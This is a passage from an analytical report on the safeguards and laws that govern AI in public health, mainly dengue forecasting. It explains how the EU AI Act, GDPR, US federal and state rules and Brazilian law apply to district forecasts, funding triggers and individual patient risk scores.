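This is a good reason not to judge an agency by its policy documents, but it is weak evidence against the safeguards themselves. The studies measure how well whole countries are governed, not whether a health department audits its software. Adjusting for income can also hide a real benefit, because if good government makes a country richer and wealth improves health, the adjustment removes part of the effect. Many safeguards also have aims other than better average health. For example, a rule that keeps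 patients' addresses from the police could achieve its purpose without changing life expectancy.

Evidence for individual safeguards is uneven. Differential privacy sets a mathematically proven limit on how much the released figures can reveal about one person, so an agency doesn't need a trial to establish that limit. The proof doesn't cover other leaks, such as an employee copying the patient list. Human approval has a weaker record, as the mammogram experiment showed, so a decision gateway may catch few errors.

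The cases from Argentina and Singapore show how safeguards fail. In Salta, outside experts found serious faults in the pregnancy model once the project became public, but they had no power to stop it. According to ITU's edition of the guidance, the system remained in use in other Argentine provinces and in at least two other countries. This supports the demand in TRUST-GPH for audits that can lead to suspension, though it doesn't prove that such audits would succeed.

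There is still a good case for adopting many of these safeguards before anyone has tested them. Some protect rights that people have regardless of any measured benefit. Patients are entitled to confidentiality, for example, whether or not it reduces dengue. Some harms are also permanent, such as the loss of privacy when someone's medical history leaks.

Waiting for trial evidence could also delay safeguards against rare harms indefinitely. Suppose 1 in 50 health agencies seriously misuses personal data each year, and a safeguard would halve that rate. A one-year trial would need about 2,300 agencies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but there are only about 200 countries.

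This argument is strongest for safeguards that take little time, such as deleting addresses after a visit, publishing the purpose of a system and keeping names out of the forecasting data. It is weaker for safeguards that could delay a response. If a community board takes four weeks to approve each change to the model, the dengue unit could spend the start of an epidemic using a model it knows is wrong. The board could let urgent corrections take effect at once and review them afterwards.

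Agencies can test the slower safeguards by measuring outcomes that are more common than scandals. A health ministry could introduce community boards in half of its districts, chosen at random, and in the rest a year later. It could then compare the two groups on how many software faults they found, how many days each software change took, and how many outbreaks residents reported before the software flagged them.

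## What the law requires

Ethical guidelines are not legally binding. Most binding rules on AI concern decisions about individuals, whereas an outbreak forecast usually concerns a whole district. If the imagined dengue unit were in an EU country and licensed its forecasting model from a company, it would have few duties specific to AI as long as the software only made forecasts. It would have many more if the software dispatched emergency teams or scored individual patients.

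### Why a district forecast is probably not high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or similar output. A random forest does this. A fixed rule that people wrote themselves, such as an alert at 70 cases, does not. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in the European Union's *Annex III*. Three entries on that list matter most to health agencies:

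- software that helps public authorities evaluate whether people are eligible for essential services, including healthcare (point 5(a))
- software that classifies emergency calls, sends out or prioritises emergency responders, or triages emergency patients (point 5(d))
- software that assesses the health risk posed by someone entering an EU country (point 7(b))

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and outbreak forecasting is not on it. Under the guidelines, software that predicts a need for emergency services falls under point 5(d) only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send them. General forecasts of floods or wildfires fall outside that point, as does software that scans social media for trending topics, which is close to what EIOS does. The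 Act includes dispatch and triage systems because, according to its preamble, they make decisions in situations that are critical for people's life and health.

A forecasting system can easily become high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people still make the decision. A dengue map could also become high-risk if it began to recommend where to send ambulances.

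Spray teams are harder to classify, because the Act doesn't define "emergency first response services" and national law determines which services count. The guidelines refer to an existing EU definition, which requires immediate and rapid assistance where there is a direct risk to, for example, public health. A team that isolates suspected Ebola patients within hours probably meets that definition, but a spray team that goes out on Thursday after a Monday alert hardly does.

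Adding a human approval step does not remove a system from the list. The company that develops it (the provider) can claim an exemption if the software only does preparatory work for a human assessment. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of software that interprets weather risks. Analysts confirm the assessment, and commanders then use it to position firefighters in advance. This is hard to distinguish from the wildfire system, since people make the final decision in both cases. The difference seems to be that the wildfire system recommends how to allocate staff, while the weather software supplies information for that decision.

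*Article 6* in the European Commission's edition of the Act requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its reasons and register the system. Software that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exemption. A provider can't avoid the rules by selling a forecasting module and a dispatch module separately if the two together serve a high-risk purpose.

All of this is the Commission's reading of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. National regulators will probably follow the Commission until the court rules.

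### When health software does become high-risk

The list explicitly includes emergency patient triage. Software that prioritizes patients in an emergency department is high-risk even if it makes no diagnosis, because a mistake can leave a particular patient waiting too long.

For access to services, the classification depends on how the agency uses the output. Software that identifies people who need preventive care is outside the high-risk list, as long as nobody uses the result to prioritise or exclude people. If it also checks whether each person is eligible for a screening, it is high-risk. The dengue unit could therefore use software to find 200 older residents who might benefit from a home visit and offer all of them one. If the unit had staff for only 20 visits and let the software choose who received them, the system would probably be high-risk.

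Greece's Eva might also be high-risk today. Greece used it to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19, and point 7(b) covers health risks posed by people entering the EU. Eva estimated risk for groups of travellers, so its developers could argue that it never assessed individuals. But that argument is weak because border staff tested individuals based on those estimates.

### Duties for high-risk systems

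Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that, by focusing on providers, the law does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the health agency decides how many alerts each officer has to clear.

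*Article 26* sets the duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system. A health agency would have to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it and notify the provider and the regulator if it may present a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
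- check that the system is in the EU's database before using it
- tell people when the system makes or assists decisions about them

The article's requirement for "support" comes closest to requiring enough time for each alert, but it sets no minimum. An agency could assign a qualified officer, give that officer far too many alerts and still appear to comply. The duty to suspend a risky system also has no numerical threshold, so an agency would need to set its own limits for error and missed outbreaks to know when the duty applies.

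*Article 27* also requires public bodies to assess the effects of most Annex III systems on fundamental rights before using them. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment covers how and how often the agency will use the system, whom it affects, the specific risks, the human oversight, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong. The agency must update the assessment when these facts change. An agency assessing a triage tool might check whether patients who speak another language receive lower priority than equally ill patients who don't.

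### Dates in force in December 2026

None of the duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them by 16 months.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| **Since 2 February 2025** | Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
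| **Since 2 August 2026** | Most other rules, including labels for some AI-generated text |
| **From 2 December 2027** | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as emergency dispatch |
| **From 2 August 2028** | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| **By 2 August 2030** | Compliance for public authorities' older high-risk systems |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. The standards matter because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

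The 2030 date gives agencies a long transition. A public hospital that starts using a triage tool in November 2027 has almost three more years to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly, in which case the rules would apply sooner. The earlier deadline could discourage a hospital from replacing a model that has become inaccurate, though routine retraining may not count as a change in design.

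The dengue unit already has some duties, even though its forecast is not high-risk. It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, but since July it no longer has to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. If it publishes an outbreak notice written by a language model, it must label the text as AI-generated unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

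The omnibus also lets agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct biases that could endanger health or lead to discrimination, including in systems outside the high-risk list. The check must be strictly necessary, other data must be inadequate for it, and the agency must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. The dengue unit could use this power to check whether its model misses more outbreaks among an ethnic minority, but the law doesn't require it to.

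### Health data and automated decisions

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), remains in force alongside the AI Act. Weekly case totals for a large district are normally not personal data, so the GDPR doesn't apply to a forecast that uses only those totals. It does apply to the patient records the unit uses to calculate the totals, and perhaps to a count of one case in a small village.

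Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of health data, but one exception allows it for public health if a law provides for the use and protects people's rights. The unit therefore doesn't need patients' consent to count cases. Article 35 requires it to assess the privacy risks before it processes health data on a large scale. Until December 2027, this assessment will often be the only one that EU law requires before a health agency starts using an AI system.

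Article 22 protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. If the decision uses health data, the public-health exception is not enough, and the agency needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so an agency should check the current wording.

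An agency can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having someone approve each result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that almost always admits patients in the order a risk score suggests. A district that loses its spray team because of a low forecast has no similar protection, since the forecast is not a decision about an identifiable person.

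### When software counts as a medical device

Software can also be subject to medical-device law, which generally requires evidence of safety and performance before sale. In the EU, software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or predicting disease. EU guidance limits this to software that benefits individual patients and excludes, for example, tools that aggregate population data or support epidemiological studies. A district forecast is therefore usually not a device, but a triage tool may be. If the triage tool is a device and its class requires an outside assessment, it falls under the AI Act's timetable for regulated products, which starts in August 2028.

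US law reaches a similar result for different reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products intended for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. Taken literally, "prevention" could include a forecast that guides mosquito control, but device regulation mainly concerns products for patients. In 2016, Congress also excluded some software from the definition of a device, including tools that help health care facilities with administration and population health management. A county health department may not count as a health care facility, so its stronger argument is that nobody intends the forecast to diagnose or treat a patient.

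Congress also excluded some software that gives doctors recommendations, if the doctors can independently review the reasons. Suppose a program uses blood tests to estimate a dengue patient's risk of severe illness. If it shows the doctor which results raised the estimate and why, it might not be a device. If it gives only a number, or sends its advice straight to the patient, the exclusion would not apply. The exclusion also doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

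### Federal rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act. Its health privacy rules let hospitals give patient data to public health authorities without the patient's permission. The federal government does set rules for its own use of AI. Campbell and colleagues described the main ones in April 2026, including Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president.

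The memorandum, issued in April 2025, classifies an AI system as "high-impact" when its output is the principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who oversee it and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and senior AI officials can grant waivers.

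The memorandum binds CDC but not a county health department. CDC's influenza forecasts are probably not high-impact, because governors and hospitals consider them alongside other information. If CDC used a forecast to divide a limited stock of antiviral drugs between states by formula, the forecast would be the principal basis for a decision that affects safety, so it should count as high-impact. The memorandum's definition is broader than the EU's list here, because it depends on how much a decision relies on the software and covers effects on whole populations.

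Executive Order 14319, issued in July 2025, requires AI models bought by federal agencies to meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. Campbell and colleagues argue that the order limits the analyses health agencies use to find disparities and decide where to direct help.

The order's direct effect is probably narrower than that. It governs the purchase of large language models, so it doesn't cover a random forest that forecasts dengue. It also doesn't forbid an agency from calculating how many outbreaks its model misses in poor districts, since that is a question of accuracy. The indirect effect could be larger. A company that wants federal contracts might remove a feature that compares results by ethnic group, and staff might avoid such comparisons without being told to.

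Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, is meant to create a single national AI policy. It authorises federal lawsuits against state AI laws and allows the government to withhold some funding from states. Campbell and colleagues warn that the order could reduce states' ability to set their own safeguards for public health AI.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, however. The federal government has to win in court or persuade Congress to act. The order also asks for draft legislation that would not override state laws on a state's own purchase and use of AI, so rules for state health departments are among the least likely to be overridden. The threat to funding is more serious, because a state that depends on federal grants may weaken its rules before any court has decided whether it must.

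A president can revoke an order, and OMB can replace a memorandum, without a vote in Congress, so a health department should check the current status of all three before relying on them in a contract.

### State rules in the United States

State legislators introduced more than 150 bills on government use of AI in 2024, and at least 30 states have issued guidance for their agencies, according to Campbell and colleagues. They describe measures in four states:

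| State | Measure | Probable effect on a state-run outbreak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Connecticut** | A policy on fairness, privacy and transparency for AI in all state agencies | Covered |
| **Maryland** | A 2024 law that requires inventories and assessments of systems with high-risk AI | Depends on the definition of high-risk |
| **Vermont** | A state division that reviews the AI systems state government develops, uses or buys | Covered |
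| **New York** | A requirement that state agencies publish details of their automated decision systems | Depends on whether a forecast counts as a decision system |

Connecticut and Vermont might review a district forecast that the EU's high-risk rules don't cover, because their measures apply based on who uses the software. But a review by a state technology office may be much less thorough than what the EU requires for high-risk systems. And because the measures apply to state government, they might not cover a forecast run by a county.

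### Brazil's rules

Brazil, where InfoDengue maps dengue risk for local health departments, regulates such tools mainly through its general data-protection law, which has applied since 2020. Like the GDPR, the law treats health data as sensitive but lets public bodies use them without consent to carry out policies established by law. Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data. Unlike the GDPR, it does not guarantee review by a person, because a 2019 amendment removed that requirement.

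A 2022 rule on medical software from Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, expressly excludes software that processes demographic and epidemiological data without a diagnostic or therapeutic purpose. A municipal dengue map therefore falls outside the rule. The map also makes no decision about a particular person, so nobody has a right to a review under Article 20.

### Three cases compared

The table applies these rules to three uses of AI. In the first, a director reads a dengue forecast and decides where to spray. In the second, the forecast acts as a pre-agreed trigger that automatically releases money to a district. In the third, software scores each patient's risk of severe dengue, and a hospital uses the score to decide whom to treat first.

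| | District forecast | Automatic release of funds | Individual risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk if the money goes to an agency | High-risk if used for emergency triage |
| **GDPR** | Covers patient records, not large district totals | The same | Applies in full, including Article 22 if nobody really decides |
| **US device law** | Usually not a device | Not a device | May be a device |
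| **OMB memorandum (federal agencies only)** | High-impact only if it is the principal basis for a significant decision | Probably high-impact if people's safety depends on the money | Presumed high-impact |
| **Brazil** | No right to a review | No right to a review | Right to request a review if fully automated |

The automatic payment involves the least human judgement of the three, but only the OMB memorandum, among the regimes in the table, is likely to require a special check on it. The AI Act's rule on benefits concerns people's eligibility, and the Commission excludes software that assesses only companies' claims. A payment to a district health office seems to be excluded for the same reason. If the software chose which households received cash before an outbreak, it would be deciding who gets a benefit and would probably be high-risk. A trigger based on a fixed number of reported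 cases, like the one in the Congolese cholera scheme, isn't AI under the Act.

Some tools combine individual scores with a population forecast. The overdose map in Pennsylvania, for example, averaged patients' risk scores by postcode. In the EU, calculating those scores would be profiling under the GDPR, even if officials saw only the averages. The map might still not be high-risk under the AI Act, because the rule that denies exemptions to systems that profile people applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

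### The gap for population tools

A forecast can therefore affect far more people than a risk score yet receive much less review. Suppose the dengue unit's model always underestimates cases in the western half of the district, where clinics report poorly. A quarter of a million people there might get less mosquito control for years. In the EU, the unit would not have to register the model, test it separately for each area or assess its effect on residents' rights. A program that ranked 200 people for home care would eventually need all the high-risk safeguards.

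Complaints are unlikely to reveal the error either. A patient who loses a place in a queue may ask why, but residents of the west would receive no decision to appeal and might never learn that a forecast existed. Privacy law can make this worse, because an agency that removes names from its data, as it should, may no longer need a privacy assessment, even though the forecast still affects the same people.

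The first argument against wider rules is that it is unclear where they would stop. Hospitals forecast bed use and weather services forecast heat, and both kinds of forecast influence who gets help. If the law treated all such forecasts as high-risk, a unit with three epidemiologists might spend weeks on documents in the middle of an epidemic, or return to a simple threshold that is less accurate but isn't AI. Officials also divided vaccine and spray teams between districts long before they had software, and elected leaders, auditors and courts can already challenge those decisions. There is also little evidence that formal assessments prevent harm.

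These objections are convincing against extending every high-risk duty to every forecast, but less so against requiring a short assessment of forecasts that determine how an agency divides scarce staff, vaccine or money. Elected leaders and courts can challenge a decision only if they can see how the agency made it. The requirement should also cover fixed formulas, because a bad formula can harm a district as much as a bad model can, and because agencies could otherwise avoid the assessment by not using AI. In an emergency, the agency could use the forecast at once and finish the assessment within, say, 30 days.

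The EU could add such forecasts to Annex III without rewriting the whole Act, because the Commission can amend the list under certain conditions. National governments may be able to act sooner. Gill-Pedro (2025) argues in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* that the required assessment is only a minimum and that national authorities may examine effects on rights more strictly before they use a system. This argument is less certain to apply to systems outside the high-risk list.

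An agency doesn't have to wait for either change. The dengue unit could publish two pages listing the model's errors in each area, the villages that report too few cases, and the name of the person who can switch the model off. Most of that information would already be in its test report.
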